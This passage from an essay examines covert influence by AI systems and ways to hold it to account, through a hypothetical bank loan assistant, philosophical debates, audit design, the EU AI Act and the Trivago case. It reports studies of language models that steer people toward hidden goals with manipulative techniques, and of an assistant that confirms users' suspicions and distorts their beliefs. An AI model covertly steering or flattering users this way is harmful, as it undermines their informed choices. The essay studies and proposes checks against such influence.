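### Finding out later

Covert influence is sometimes discovered. Ana might learn how the assistant presented the loans and then decide whether she stands by her choice, as Christman's test requires. The public has also learned of several covert practices, or plans for them. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about detecting when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Facebook called the report misleading and denied using such information to target advertisements. A whistleblower described Cambridge Analytica's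 profiling of voters, and researchers documented the change to Uber's map.

Journalists, insiders and researchers made these discoveries, often with information that the people affected did not have. None came from a targeted person reflecting on her own choices. Later reflection can therefore restore some of what covert influence takes away, but only if someone else supplies the facts.

The facts may also be too general to show whether a particular person was influenced. If a newspaper revealed that the assistant had raised the share of expensive loans from 30% to 38%, Ana would know what the bank had done to its customers but not whether it had changed her own choice. Christman's test requires her to reflect on how her preference came about, and she still wouldn't know that. But she could reasonably object to the bank's conduct and perhaps switch to another loan, whereas a voter who learned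 of similar influence after an election could not take back her vote.

### Checks that do not wait for a complaint

The argument is much weaker against safeguards that the affected person does not have to start. Ana has to request an explanation or lodge an appeal herself, which she has no reason to do if she suspects nothing, but an auditor can investigate without her. The difference between 30 and 38 in 100 cannot be seen in a single conversation, but the bank can calculate it from its records, and a regulator could require it to do so.

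Because it is hard to show that any one person was manipulated, Susser and colleagues also recommend judging manipulative practices, which are strategies that a reasonable person would expect to result in manipulation. An investigator would ask whether the company tried to conceal its influence, whether it meant to exploit weaknesses and how closely it targeted individuals. The investigator would not have to prove that Ana would otherwise have chosen the cheaper loan. Susser and colleagues add that people who do not know how companies use data to influence them cannot be left to defend themselves.

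Susser likewise wants more accountability because the influence is hard to detect. He proposes that designers sometimes interrupt a smooth experience to show users what a system is doing, and that companies disclose the aims of their adaptive systems and how those systems work. Because these companies often profit from acting against users' interests, he also proposes a strict duty of care, requiring them to build systems that advance those interests beyond any doubt.

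Such measures fit Bovens's definition of accountability, which does not require the forum to be the person affected. Covert influence therefore escapes the kinds of accountability that depend on Ana to notice and complain, but not all kinds. A duty to serve her interests might not solve the whole problem. If the assistant secretly steered her to the cheaper loan, the bank could say it had met the duty, but by the standards of Susser and colleagues it would still have manipulated her. Susser acknowledges that even well-meaning systems may raise this question and leaves it open.

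### Power over many people

In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (2022), the philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar question the focus on individual manipulation. They consider objections to automated influence based on privacy, exploitation and manipulation, and argue that each is more convincing as an objection to the structure of society than to how one party treats another. They think the real problem is a crisis of legitimacy, in which companies hold power that nobody has properly justified.

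On this view, the main problem with the loan assistant is that the bank can change the choices of 8 customers in 100 when it likes, without having to justify this power to them. Pettit's account of domination supports a similar complaint, because he objects to unchecked power even when nobody uses it badly. Susser also stresses power, citing the philosopher Robert Goodin's principle that people have a special responsibility to protect anyone whose interests are vulnerable to their choices. He adds that large teams build these systems, so perhaps nobody feels responsible for their effects.

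If the wrong lies in the bank's power, it matters less that nobody can identify the 8 borrowers. A legislature can ask whether a lender should be allowed to steer its customers, and within what limits, without settling what happened to Ana. Secrecy also matters less, because a platform that openly announced how it steered a hundred million people might still have more power than any company should.

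But an objection to the bank's power does not replace Ana's own complaint. Two customers may be equally subject to that power even if only one of them has a loan she would disown if she knew how she came to choose it. New limits on the bank would protect later customers from the same treatment, but neither woman could learn from them whether her choice had been her own.

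## The view that accountability mechanisms can themselves manipulate

In an exchange in the journal *Philosophy & Technology* between 2022 and 2024 that began with credit scores, some philosophers argued that an institution can manipulate people by being open with them, even if everything it tells them is true. For example, a letter explaining why a bank refused Ana a loan also affects what she does next. She may pay off a debt, appeal, apply elsewhere or give up. The bank cares which she does, and it chooses the wording of the letter.

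### How publishing a credit score could discipline borrowers

Hao Wang started the exchange with *Transparency as Manipulation?* (2022). He thinks most writers on transparency ask only how much information to release and ignore the power of those who release it. His main example is the FICO score, which over 90 per cent of American lenders use to judge how likely people are to repay. Anyone can find out what kinds of data go into the score, where the data come from and which facts count.

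Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, reconstructs Wang's argument. People who learn that FICO rewards prompt payment have a reason to pay on time. Gradually they stop seeing this as one company's criterion and come to regard it as natural and necessary, which Wang calls the objectification of norms. Because they see the score as scientific and neutral, they are less likely to ask whether it is arbitrary, discriminatory or unfair. Lenders benefit because they can charge these disciplined borrowers higher interest with less risk of default. Wang concludes that a powerful company that gains this way exploits people's vulnerabilities and so manipulates them.

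Vredenburgh and Vaassen see adapting to known rules as a sign of autonomy. If Ana paid off her debts after reading the bank's letter, they could call this successful planning, while Wang might call it discipline. Pamuk had a similar worry about explanations that tell people how to comply without justifying the rule. Wang's argument goes further because it also applies to a lender that publishes its criteria in full. He thinks disclosure is inadequate if nobody challenges the power behind it, though he does not want lenders to keep their criteria secret.

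### Whether such influence is bad

Ulrik Franke replied in 2022. According to Wang's summary, Franke agrees that companies can use transparency to influence behaviour, but denies that this settles whether the influence is good or bad. He suggests asking whether a person would still want to act as she does if she knew what caused her to want it, a test he takes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. One borrower might learn that FICO penalises late payment because lenders would go bankrupt if people stopped repaying, and be content to keep paying promptly. Another might learn that FICO tolerates some extra debt because lenders profit from the interest, and decide to pay cash. Like Christman's test of authenticity, this one can give different results for two people given the same information.

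Franke also points out that nobody can examine the causes of everything they do. Wang accepts this in his 2023 answer but argues that the question is political, not a matter of personal choice. He says a democracy needs citizens who can reflect when they want to, even if they seldom do, so society has a duty to build systems that preserve this capacity. He compares people who don't mind being manipulated to happy slaves, whose contentment would not make slavery acceptable. The comparison shows that people's approval of a system cannot establish that it is just, but it doesn't show that credit scoring is unjust or that publishing the criteria amounts to manipulation.

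Wang adds that companies can use openness to soothe the public and regulators. He mentions projects by Google and Facebook to make their algorithms easier to explain, and the criticism that such efforts are "ethics washing", meant to avoid stricter rules. In Bovens's terms, a company that uses openness this way is trying to influence the forum that judges it.

### Klenk's objections to Wang

Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, thinks Wang is right that transparency can manipulate but wrong about why. People generally follow norms and often treat them as objective. If that counts as a vulnerability, it is unclear why other universal traits, such as sociability, do not. Accepting a norm uncritically can also leave people with false beliefs whether or not anyone has power over them, so this risk does not explain why Wang emphasizes unequal power so much.

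Wang could answer that disclosure keeps people in an unfair system by making them less likely to challenge it. Klenk replies that the system already existed, and that failing to free people from it is different from harming them. He also finds it hard to believe that they would be better off knowing nothing. This last point is persuasive, but that distinction is less so. Suppose borrowers were about to win a campaign for a fairer score, and a reassuring disclosure ended it. They would have lost something, even though their position stayed the same. Still, Klenk is right that it is unclear whether disclosure has this effect in practice.

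Klenk proposes a different definition, the indifference view. It defines manipulation as influence that aims at some effect through means not chosen to reveal reasons to the target. A politician who puts foreign-looking people in an advertisement to stir up racial hatred manipulates voters, because he did not choose the picture to show them why they should vote for him. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, accepts that someone can manipulate even with good arguments, if she uses them only because they work.

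On this definition, whether an organisation is manipulating people depends less on why it is being transparent than on why it chose a particular method. Suppose it explains its algorithm in a video. It is manipulating people if it chose a video to win favour with users and researchers rather than because people learn more that way, even if the content is accurate.

### The dispute over liberty

Franke's second reply, in 2024, drew on Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative liberty, or freedom from external constraints, and positive liberty, or living in line with one's "higher self". In Ian Carter's image, negative liberty concerns how many doors are open to a person, and positive liberty concerns her reasons for going through them. Berlin warned that positive liberty is easier to get wrong and to abuse, because people in power can claim to know what others really want. Franke sees the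 same danger in regulating transparency to protect people's true interests. He thinks Wang's view carries more of this danger, but that Klenk's view also carries it indirectly, because helping people make better decisions also promotes positive liberty.

In *Liberty, Manipulation, and Algorithmic Transparency*, Klenk (2024) replies that he asks institutions only for useful information, which negative liberty also requires because people need to know which options are open to them. For example, a lender could truthfully state that an algorithm's output determines a customer's credit rating, but this would not guide someone who didn't know what a credit rating was. Klenk adds that his definition of manipulation concerns how people are influenced and does not prescribe what they should want. He also thinks manipulation can sometimes be permissible, so calling something manipulation does not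 settle whether to forbid it.

This answers most of Franke's worry. But a regulator who enforced Klenk's standard would have to decide which facts give Ana a reason to act, and might decide badly. Being able to ask customers what they needed to know would reduce that risk.

### One letter under three definitions

Suppose the bank's letter gives Ana the lending rule, the debts it counted and her right to appeal. It adds that four out of five appeals fail, that a review takes eight weeks, and that many applicants succeed by reducing their debts and applying again. The bank tested several letters, all truthful, and chose this one because it led to the fewest appeals.

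An accurate average can mislead someone whose case is not typical. Suppose that 20 of every 100 appeals succeed, and that 25 of the 100 come from people who can prove that the bank's records are out of date. If 15 of those 25 succeed, their success rate is 60 per cent, compared with about 7 per cent (5 of 75) for everyone else. Ana has proof that she repaid the car loan, so she needs the 60 per cent figure, but the letter omits it. The wording of the average may matter too. The bank could have written that one appeal in five succeeds, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90 per cent survive than if they hear that 10 per cent die.

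Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, so whether the letter manipulates Ana depends on what she can easily find out. She can see that it discourages appeals, but not why the bank chose this version or how often people like her win. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, objects that the definition is unclear unless it specifies what must be hidden, whether that is the intended result, the psychological mechanism or the way the influence was produced. If the intended result must be hidden, the letter may not be manipulative, because Ana could guess that the bank would prefer her not to appeal. If it is enough that the bank concealed how it chose the wording, the letter probably is manipulative.

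If manipulation means exploiting vulnerability, whether the bank manipulates a customer depends on her circumstances. The bank exploits Ana if it relies on the eight-week wait to deter people who need money quickly, but it could send the same letter to a customer with ample savings without exploiting any weakness of hers. Wang took this definition from Susser and colleagues, but as Klenk points out, they treat exploitation as a means of manipulation and hiddenness as what defines it. On their account, openly exploiting a weakness is not manipulation.

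On the indifference view, the letter is manipulative because the bank chose it to reduce appeals rather than to help customers decide whether to appeal. This remains true even if Ana appeals anyway and wins. But if an employee had written the same letter in a sincere attempt to help, it would not be manipulative, however many people it discouraged. An investigator would therefore need the bank's records of how it chose the wording. Klenk suggests comparing the method an influencer chose with the one it would have chosen if it had aimed to reveal reasons. Here, the comparison would show that the bank left out the 60 per cent figure.

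This can happen without anyone at the bank intending it. Software can test several versions of a letter and automatically keep the one that leads to the fewest appeals. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that standard accounts of manipulation assume an intention or attitude that often cannot be found when algorithms select what people see on social media. He would focus instead on the risks to users' autonomy. Klenk looks at what a means of influence is for, which does not require anyone to have intended its effects. On this view, the letter would still be manipulative because the software's function is to reduce appeals.

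Klenk's definition is the most useful of the three for judging an institution that sends the same letter to thousands of people, because the verdict does not change with each reader. But it may cover too much, a danger Klenk acknowledges. He says that dressing up for a job interview does not look like manipulation, yet his definition seems to include a candidate who wears a suit purely to make a good impression. It also seems to include a bank that copies standard wording just to satisfy a regulator. *An Elusive Concept* (2025), a chapter reviewing attempts to define manipulation, raises the suspicion that no definition can succeed.

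### If manipulation can be open

Whether disclosure can end manipulation depends on how manipulation is defined. If manipulation has to be hidden, it ends once a person is fully aware of the influence. Klenk objects that this definition encourages regulators to train people to detect manipulation when they should be restraining the manipulators. If manipulation can be open, disclosure cannot be a complete remedy, because a person can know exactly what someone is doing to her and still give in.

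Ordinary examples support the second position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people commonly describe nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure as manipulation, though they are hard to miss. Klenk adds the "roach motel", a design that makes a subscription so tiresome to cancel that customers keep paying, often knowing why it is so hard. Sunstein calls such deliberate obstacles "sludge". A bank could obstruct appeals in the same way by accepting them only on paper, in person and on weekday mornings. Ana would still have to take a morning off work to appeal, even if the bank admitted that it wanted to put people off.

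A defender of the hidden-influence definition could agree that this is wrong but deny that it is manipulation. Either way, Ana needs an easier procedure as well as more information. The label matters more where a rule prohibits manipulation, because the definition then determines whether the rule covers open obstacles.

Transparency can also change how a company influences people. *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (Boleslavsky, Jungbauer and Shadmehr, 2026) models a platform that prefers to sell the more profitable of two products, much as Ana's bank prefers to sell the more expensive loan. An algorithm decides which product the consumer sees first, depending on which suits her better. If the algorithm is opaque, the platform puts the profitable product first. If it is transparent, the consumer knows how the order relates to her needs and treats it as evidence, so the platform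 can design the algorithm to persuade her. Transparency helps consumers when the algorithm discourages them from looking further, but harms some or all of them when it encourages them to look further. This is a theoretical result, not a finding about actual shoppers, but it shows that understanding an algorithm does not guarantee that people will be better off.

### Explanations that exhaust people

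Explanations might also weaken people's control even when nobody is trying to influence them. *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI* (Margondai and Mouloua, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which too much explanation tires people. Its main assumption is that an explanation makes people question their own judgement, for instance by wondering whether the AI considered something they missed. This questioning uses up working memory, the limited capacity to hold information in mind. When the demand exceeds that capacity, people in the model feel less in control and eventually stop using the system.

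The model represents a person's sense of control as a quantity that drifts up or down over time, with random fluctuations. The rate of drift depends on the amount of explanation, *I*, on a scale from 0 to 5:

drift = 0.10 − 0.05 × *I* − 0.01 × *I*²

One unit of time is about 10 minutes. At level 1 the drift is +0.04, so the sense of control tends to grow. That sense starts to decline once *I* passes about 1.53, and at level 4 the drift is −0.26. Someone who can hold four items in working memory gives up when her sense of control falls to half its starting value, which takes about 25 minutes on average at level 4. Someone who can hold six items lasts about 43 minutes.

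Margondai and Mouloua tested the model by simulating its equations thousands of times. The simulations matched their predictions closely, but this shows only that the simulations follow the equations, not that people do. When they published the model in January 2026, experiments on people were still under way. They chose the parameters to fit earlier findings that complex explanations can lead to worse decisions, but those findings do not show that a loss of perceived control is the cause. They also report that decisions are best at level 2, but their formula for decision quality, 10 × *I* × exp(−0.04 × *I*²), peaks at about 3.5.

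"Autonomy" in this model means feeling in control, which is different from being able to govern one's own life. Ana felt in control when the chat assistant steered her toward the more expensive loan, and she might feel less in control while reading a difficult letter that helped her win an appeal. The model also fits a long session with an AI system better than it fits a letter, which she can put down and reread the next day.

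Margondai and Mouloua suggest that AI systems should monitor users' mental state and give them less information when they are tired. They acknowledge that such monitoring could enable surveillance or manipulation, and that people with less working memory might miss information they need. If Ana's bank could decide that she was too tired to hear why it had refused her, it would have an excuse to withhold its reasons whenever it wanted. A short letter with the details attached would reduce the burden on her without giving the bank that power.

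### Whether the fault lies in explanation itself

Every explanation has to leave things out and put something first, so it influences its reader. This is not a reason to object to explanation as such, because the bank would also influence Ana by telling her nothing, since she would be less likely to discover the old car loan. However, the fact that some influence is unavoidable does not excuse deliberate influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man on a crowded train who is bound to bump into other passengers, but is not therefore entitled to push a rival for a job out of the door to make him miss his interview.

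Most of these arguments therefore identify a risk that depends on how an institution designs its explanations. The bank could replace the average success rate with the rate for people like Ana, and it could shorten a letter that tired its readers. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) treats the choice of what to disclose as a design problem, and looks for explanations that do not lead people to harm themselves by how they respond. But the bank designs its own explanations, and Ana cannot tell from one truthful letter which other versions it rejected, though an auditor with access to the test results could. In experiments reported in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), people likewise seldom noticed when researchers had altered an AI system's explanations to sway them.

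Wang's argument is the closest to an objection to explanation itself, because better wording would not resolve it. If people stop questioning a lending rule once they know it, a clear and honest letter could have this effect as easily as a deceptive one. The bank could reduce the risk by giving its reasons for the rule and letting customers challenge the rule as well as their own results. The size of the risk depends on whether publishing a rule makes people less likely to question it, which Klenk leaves as an open empirical question.

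## The view that accountability can be extended to covert influence

Ana had no reason to complain about the chat assistant that steered her toward the more expensive loan, but a regulator could examine the assistant without waiting for her. Defenders of this view argue that the duty to act should move from the affected person to the companies that build and use AI systems, to auditors and regulators, and to groups that can object on behalf of many people. One reason, which Bogiatzis-Gibbons gives in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, is that the fault may lie in what a system does in aggregate, while an appeal can address only a single decision.

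### Auditing the loan assistant

Suppose a regulator suspects that the assistant sells expensive loans to people who would not otherwise take them. It could require the bank to send customers at random to either the assistant or a plain web page that describes both loans. The two groups should then be alike in income, debts and preferences, so if clearly more people in the assistant's group take the expensive loan, the assistant is the likely cause. Nobody has to establish what any one customer would have done, which was the obstacle to Ana's claim.

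How many customers the audit needs depends on the size of the effect. In the earlier example, 30 in 100 customers chose the expensive loan on the web page and 38 in 100 chose it after using the assistant. By convention, an auditor accepts a 5 per cent risk of reporting an effect that does not exist (the significance level) and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting one that does (the power). The values from the normal distribution that match these choices are 1.96 and 0.84, so the number needed in each group is roughly

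(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.38 × 0.62) ÷ (0.38 − 0.30)² ≈ 546

About 550 customers in each group would therefore be enough. In a bank with 100,000 customers, the two groups together would make up just over 1 per cent.

Smaller effects are much harder to detect. If the assistant raised the share only from 30 to 34 per cent, the audit would need over 2,100 people in each group. If an audit with 550 people in each group finds a rise of 8 points, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 14. An average also may not show who is affected. Suppose the assistant mainly influences customers who are behind on their bills, and they make up a tenth of the total. To study them separately with the same precision, the auditor would need 5,500 people in each group.

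The audit also requires access, a comparison and a standard. The bank controls the assistant, so the regulator needs legal power to order the random assignment and see the results. It must be able to use that power repeatedly, because the bank could retrain the assistant the day after an audit. The regulator also has to choose the comparison carefully. The web page must list one loan first too, so the audit measures the assistant's effect only relative to that page. The bank might prefer a comparison with its own sales staff, who might sell even more of the expensive loans.

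Finally, a rise from 30 to 38 per cent could be innocent. The assistant may have explained the longer loan to people who needed low monthly payments and had misunderstood the page. The auditor therefore needs an agreed standard for when influence is undue. One option would be to tell both groups afterwards how the bank had presented the loans and let everyone switch loans for free. If far more people in the assistant's group switched, that would be good evidence that the assistant had led them to choices they did not endorse.

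### Google DeepMind's experiments on manipulation

AI developers have begun to run randomised experiments on their own models. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments in which researchers at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The experiments covered public policy, investment and health. In the investment task, people divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a safe fund and a risky one, discussed the choice with the model for at least five exchanges, and then divided the money again. They could also stake a small bonus on their final choice.

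The model had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund. For some participants, it was instructed to use particular manipulative techniques. For others, it was given only the goal and instructed not to deceive anyone or make up facts. A third group read cards that also favoured one side and never used the model.

The researchers used software to look for eight manipulative techniques in the public-policy chats, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3 per cent of the model's replies when they told it to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when they gave it only the goal. The second figure is more relevant to Ana's bank, which is more likely to tell an assistant to sell than to manipulate.

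In the investment task, people who talked to the model moved toward its goal more often than people who read the cards, and more of them staked their bonus. But telling the model to manipulate people often made no clear difference to the results. People were less likely to adopt the model's view if it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely if it had disparaged another group or made people doubt their surroundings. These findings are only suggestive, because they are correlations and the researchers did not adjust for the number they tested.

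In the health experiments, how influential the model appeared depended heavily on what it was compared with. When the model was given only a goal, it was less likely than the cards to strengthen a view people already leaned toward. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the cards may have been unusually persuasive because they looked like reviews from a focus group. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so an audit in London may reveal little about the effects on customers in Delhi.

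None of this shows that the people who changed their minds were manipulated. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of results "persuasive efficacy" because it also counts people whom the model convinced with good reasons. Talking with the model may have helped some of them understand the funds better than the cards did.

Google DeepMind's internal ethics board, chaired by independent academics, supervised the research. This protects participants but is not an outside check on the findings. The researchers collected 5,401 human judgements to test the software that identified manipulative techniques, and they published their protocols so others can repeat the experiments.

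In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, several of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, published large experiments on political persuasion by AI models in *Science*. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, the models persuaded people mainly by giving them many facts, and tailoring messages to the individual added little. An auditor who counted only appeals to fear and guilt would miss this kind of influence, although it is also the hardest kind to call manipulation.

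### What Anthropic found in real conversations

Experiments with invented funds and paid participants cannot show how often people come to harm in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. The researchers came from Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto. They used software to find conversations that could distort a person's beliefs about reality, or in which people left moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude.

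A severe risk of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them. The risks were concentrated in personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software development. A transcript seldom shows what someone did next, so these figures measure the potential for harm. Signs that a person had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations.

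In most of these cases, unlike Ana's, nobody was trying to sell the user anything. Typically, people asked Claude to confirm a suspicion or write a message to a partner, and Claude did so. But the study supports the case for moving the duty to act away from users. Most people who had adopted false beliefs continued to express them and expressed no regret. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe risk received a higher share of positive ratings than average. A company that waited for complaints would miss many of these cases, and one that trained its assistant to please users might make them more common.

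On a four-step scale from none to severe, over 95 per cent of the software's ratings were within one step of human ones. That is a loose check for such rare events. If the software wrongly rated 1 harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076 per cent. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise. They also had no comparison group, so they cannot show that Claude caused the beliefs. The regulator's audit of the bank would avoid both studies' main weaknesses, because it would randomly assign real customers making real choices.

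### Tarsney's stricter standard for AI

Counting the techniques used and measuring changes of mind don't settle which influence is wrongful. The philosopher Christian Tarsney offers an answer in *Deception and manipulation in generative AI* (2025). He defines a statement as manipulative if it leads people toward choices they would not endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, roughly, with the relevant information and time to think it over. A statement is deceptive if it leads them toward beliefs they would not endorse under those conditions. He argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than people ordinarily apply to one another, partly because AI systems could deceive and manipulate on an unprecedented scale.

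This definition suits an audit because no one has to prove what the bank or its software intended. It also covers true statements. If the assistant's accurate but lopsided description led Ana to a loan she would reject after a week with all the figures, the description was manipulative. The bank could test for this by giving a sample of borrowers all the figures and a week to consider them. However, unlike the definition that Susser and colleagues use, this one doesn't count secretly steering Ana to the cheaper loan as manipulation if she would endorse choosing it.

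Tarsney proposes two protections. "Extreme transparency" would require those who publish AI-generated content to disclose how they produced it, such as the model and prompt they used. Defensive systems would check AI-generated statements and add missing context. If such a system read the chat alongside Ana, it could point out that the assistant had barely mentioned the cheaper loan and show her the total cost of each loan. She would no longer have to notice the omission herself, but she would have to trust whoever supplied the defensive system. If the bank supplied it, the bank would have much the same reason to favour the expensive loan.

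### What the AI Act prohibits

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative uses of AI since 2 February 2025. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), lists four conditions that must all hold for the ban in Article 5(1)(a) to apply. First, someone must put an AI system on the market, put it into service or use it. Second, the system must deploy subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Third, the techniques must have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. Fourth, they must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it.

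The full wording, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, makes the third condition stricter. The system must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.

This ban can cover influence that people could consciously perceive, because subliminal techniques are only one of the kinds it names. The words "or the effect" mean that a company need not have aimed to distort anyone's behaviour. Under Recital 29, part of the act's explanatory preamble, nobody needs to have intended significant harm either. But the word "purposefully" still applies to manipulative techniques. If the bank's assistant learned to favour the expensive loan because the bank had rewarded it for revenue, the bank could argue that nobody had chosen the technique on purpose. A regulator could reply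 that the bank had chosen the reward and kept the assistant running after seeing its sales figures.

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like the first provision, it applies only when a system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. It does not mention hidden or purposeful techniques, so it can cover exploitation that the victim notices. Recital 29, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists people in extreme poverty as an example of a vulnerable group. If the bank's assistant pushed the expensive loan hardest on customers who could not pay their rent, this provision might fit better than the first. It would probably not cover someone whose only vulnerability was a recent divorce.

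The European Commission published guidelines on these bans in February 2025 and a final version that July. The guidelines go through the conditions one by one, but the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes that they are not binding. *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI*, a Reuters report (Foo, 2025), summarised one consequence as a ban on websites using AI to trick people into spending money. That summary is broader than the legal article, which still requires significant harm. Under Recital 29, ordinary advertising that complies with the law is also not in itself harmful manipulation.

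In the case of Ana's bank, harm would probably be the hardest condition to prove. An extra €300 over the life of a loan may not be significant for one borrower. But the article also covers harm to groups, and the recital includes harm that accumulates over time. If the assistant changed the choices of 8,000 borrowers and each lost €300, their combined loss would be €2.4 million. A regulator could rely on that figure and on the randomised audit, whereas Ana alone could show only a 21 per cent chance that the assistant had changed her choice. It is uncertain whether courts will add up small losses this way.

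According to *Chapter II*, a guide to the EU AI Act, fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, and users' consent does not make a banned practice lawful. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the purpose of both bans as protecting people's ability to make autonomous decisions. But the bans protect that ability only where its loss comes with significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish the harm of being manipulated from the harm that may result, and the act does not punish the first kind when it occurs alone.

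### Disclosure rules and laws still to come

Article 50 of the AI Act requires chatbots to be designed so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. It also requires disclosure of certain AI-generated content, such as realistic fake images of real people. The rule on chatbots has applied since August 2026. Under this rule, Ana would know that she was talking to software, but not that the bank had rewarded the software for selling expensive loans.

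A proposed Digital Fairness Act may go further. The Commission consulted the public in 2025 on manipulative design, addictive features and unfair personalisation online, and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on it, so it would not protect Ana in December 2026.

China regulates emotional influence more directly. Its rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. A December 2025 draft from its internet regulator prohibited providers from emotionally manipulating users or making dependence on the service a design goal. The rules target AI companions, so a bank's loan assistant might well fall outside them.

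### How Australia punished Trivago

A court can punish hidden steering without a special law on AI. Trivago, a website that compares hotel prices, told Australians that it would quickly and easily help them find the cheapest rates. But its algorithm gave great weight to how much each booking site paid Trivago per click. In January 2020 the Federal Court found that this had misled consumers, as the ACCC, Australia's consumer regulator, reported in *Trivago misled consumers about hotel room rates*. Trivago appealed the decision and lost.

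Trivago's own data showed that it had given the top position to a more expensive offer over a cheaper one in 66.8 per cent of listings. Nobody had to identify which travellers would otherwise have booked a cheaper room to establish that the company had misled consumers. According to the ACCC's *Trivago to pay $44.7 million in penalties for misleading consumers*, Trivago admitted that from December 2016 to September 2019 it received about 58 million Australian dollars in fees for clicks on offers that were not the cheapest. Consumers overpaid by about 38 million dollars for the rooms in those offers.

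Mondaq's *When Systems Decide*, a lawyers' guide, explains that the court judged Trivago on the overall impression its website created, not on any single false statement. Companies therefore take a legal risk when they present a self-serving automated ranking as neutral. Ana's bank would face a similar argument in Australia if it called its assistant an impartial adviser. The guide also describes a 2024 ruling by Australia's High Court against a college that had removed safeguards from its enrolment process. As a result, unsuitable students took on large debts. The college was liable because the harm was foreseeable, and nobody had to prove that its managers had wanted it.

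The Trivago case was easier than Ana's in two ways. First, offers for the same hotel room can be compared objectively by price, whereas Ana's two loans differ in length as well as cost, and some customers have good reason to prefer the more expensive one. Second, Trivago had made a clear public promise to help people find cheap rates, and a company that had made no such promise would be harder to accuse of misleading anyone.

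Trivago's penalty came in April 2022, more than five years after the conduct began, and was smaller than the fees it had received for the more expensive offers. The penalty also did not itself repay travellers. A regulator could go further with Ana's bank and make it write to every customer who took the longer, more expensive loan through the assistant, explain what the audit had found and offer a free switch. The 8 borrowers in 100 whose choice the assistant had changed could then undo it, even though nobody knew who they were, and customers who preferred the longer loan could keep it.

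### Giving groups the power to object

Regulators may lack the money or the will to act, so some writers want organised groups to have powers of their own. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that people should be able to contest AI companies' decisions collectively. They build on Pettit's argument for contestation but focus on decisions that affect the public, such as how a chatbot may behave or what role it may play in political persuasion.

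They name three conditions. People need to be able to organise, because a group can pool money and expertise that individuals lack. Powers must be separated, so that the company does not judge every objection to its own conduct. Groups also need independent sources of information. If Ana belonged to a borrowers' association with these advantages, it could compare hundreds of members' chats and bring a joint complaint.

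Companies already consult the public. Anthropic recruited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for Claude, and Meta has tried citizens' assemblies. Cohen and Suzor object that companies usually choose the questions and decide what to do with the answers. The bank could ask its customers whether the assistant should sound formal or friendly, and call this participation, without asking whether the assistant should sell loans.

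Bogiatzis-Gibbons would give the public democratic control over AI, which goes further than a right to object. The weaker form covers only governments' use of AI, which would have to be transparent, follow properly enacted laws and answer to an authority independent of the executive. The stronger form also covers private companies and lets the public decide whether AI should be used in a field at all. For instance, a citizens' assembly might conclude that a lender should never let software that it rewards for sales give people financial advice. That decision would apply to every lender, without an audit of each one.

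Bogiatzis-Gibbons accepts that democratic decisions are costly and that there are far too many AI systems for the public to decide on each one. He also recognizes that experts could capture an assembly, and recommends that it hear from competing experts. AI systems help select the news that citizens rely on, so covert influence could also reach an assembly's members.

### Whether auditors can do the job

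One objection is that the evidence lies in private conversations. People tell chat assistants about their debts, illnesses and marriages, and they might resent an auditor reading this information as much as a company exploiting it. Sharma and colleagues reduced this problem by having software classify the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones, so that researchers could study patterns without reading individual chats. But privacy limits also confined them to analysing each conversation separately, so they could not follow a person over months, the timescale on which Xu and colleagues expect some of the worst harms to develop.

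Auditors could instead pose as customers. That protects real people's privacy, but a system that adapts to each user may treat an invented one differently. When Akbulut and colleagues ran conversations with simulated participants, the model used manipulative techniques more often than with real people. An audit based on simulated users might therefore exaggerate the problem, and a company could dismiss the result as artificial. The randomised audit of the bank mostly avoids both difficulties. It needs only each customer's group and choice of loan, so auditors don't have to read any chats.

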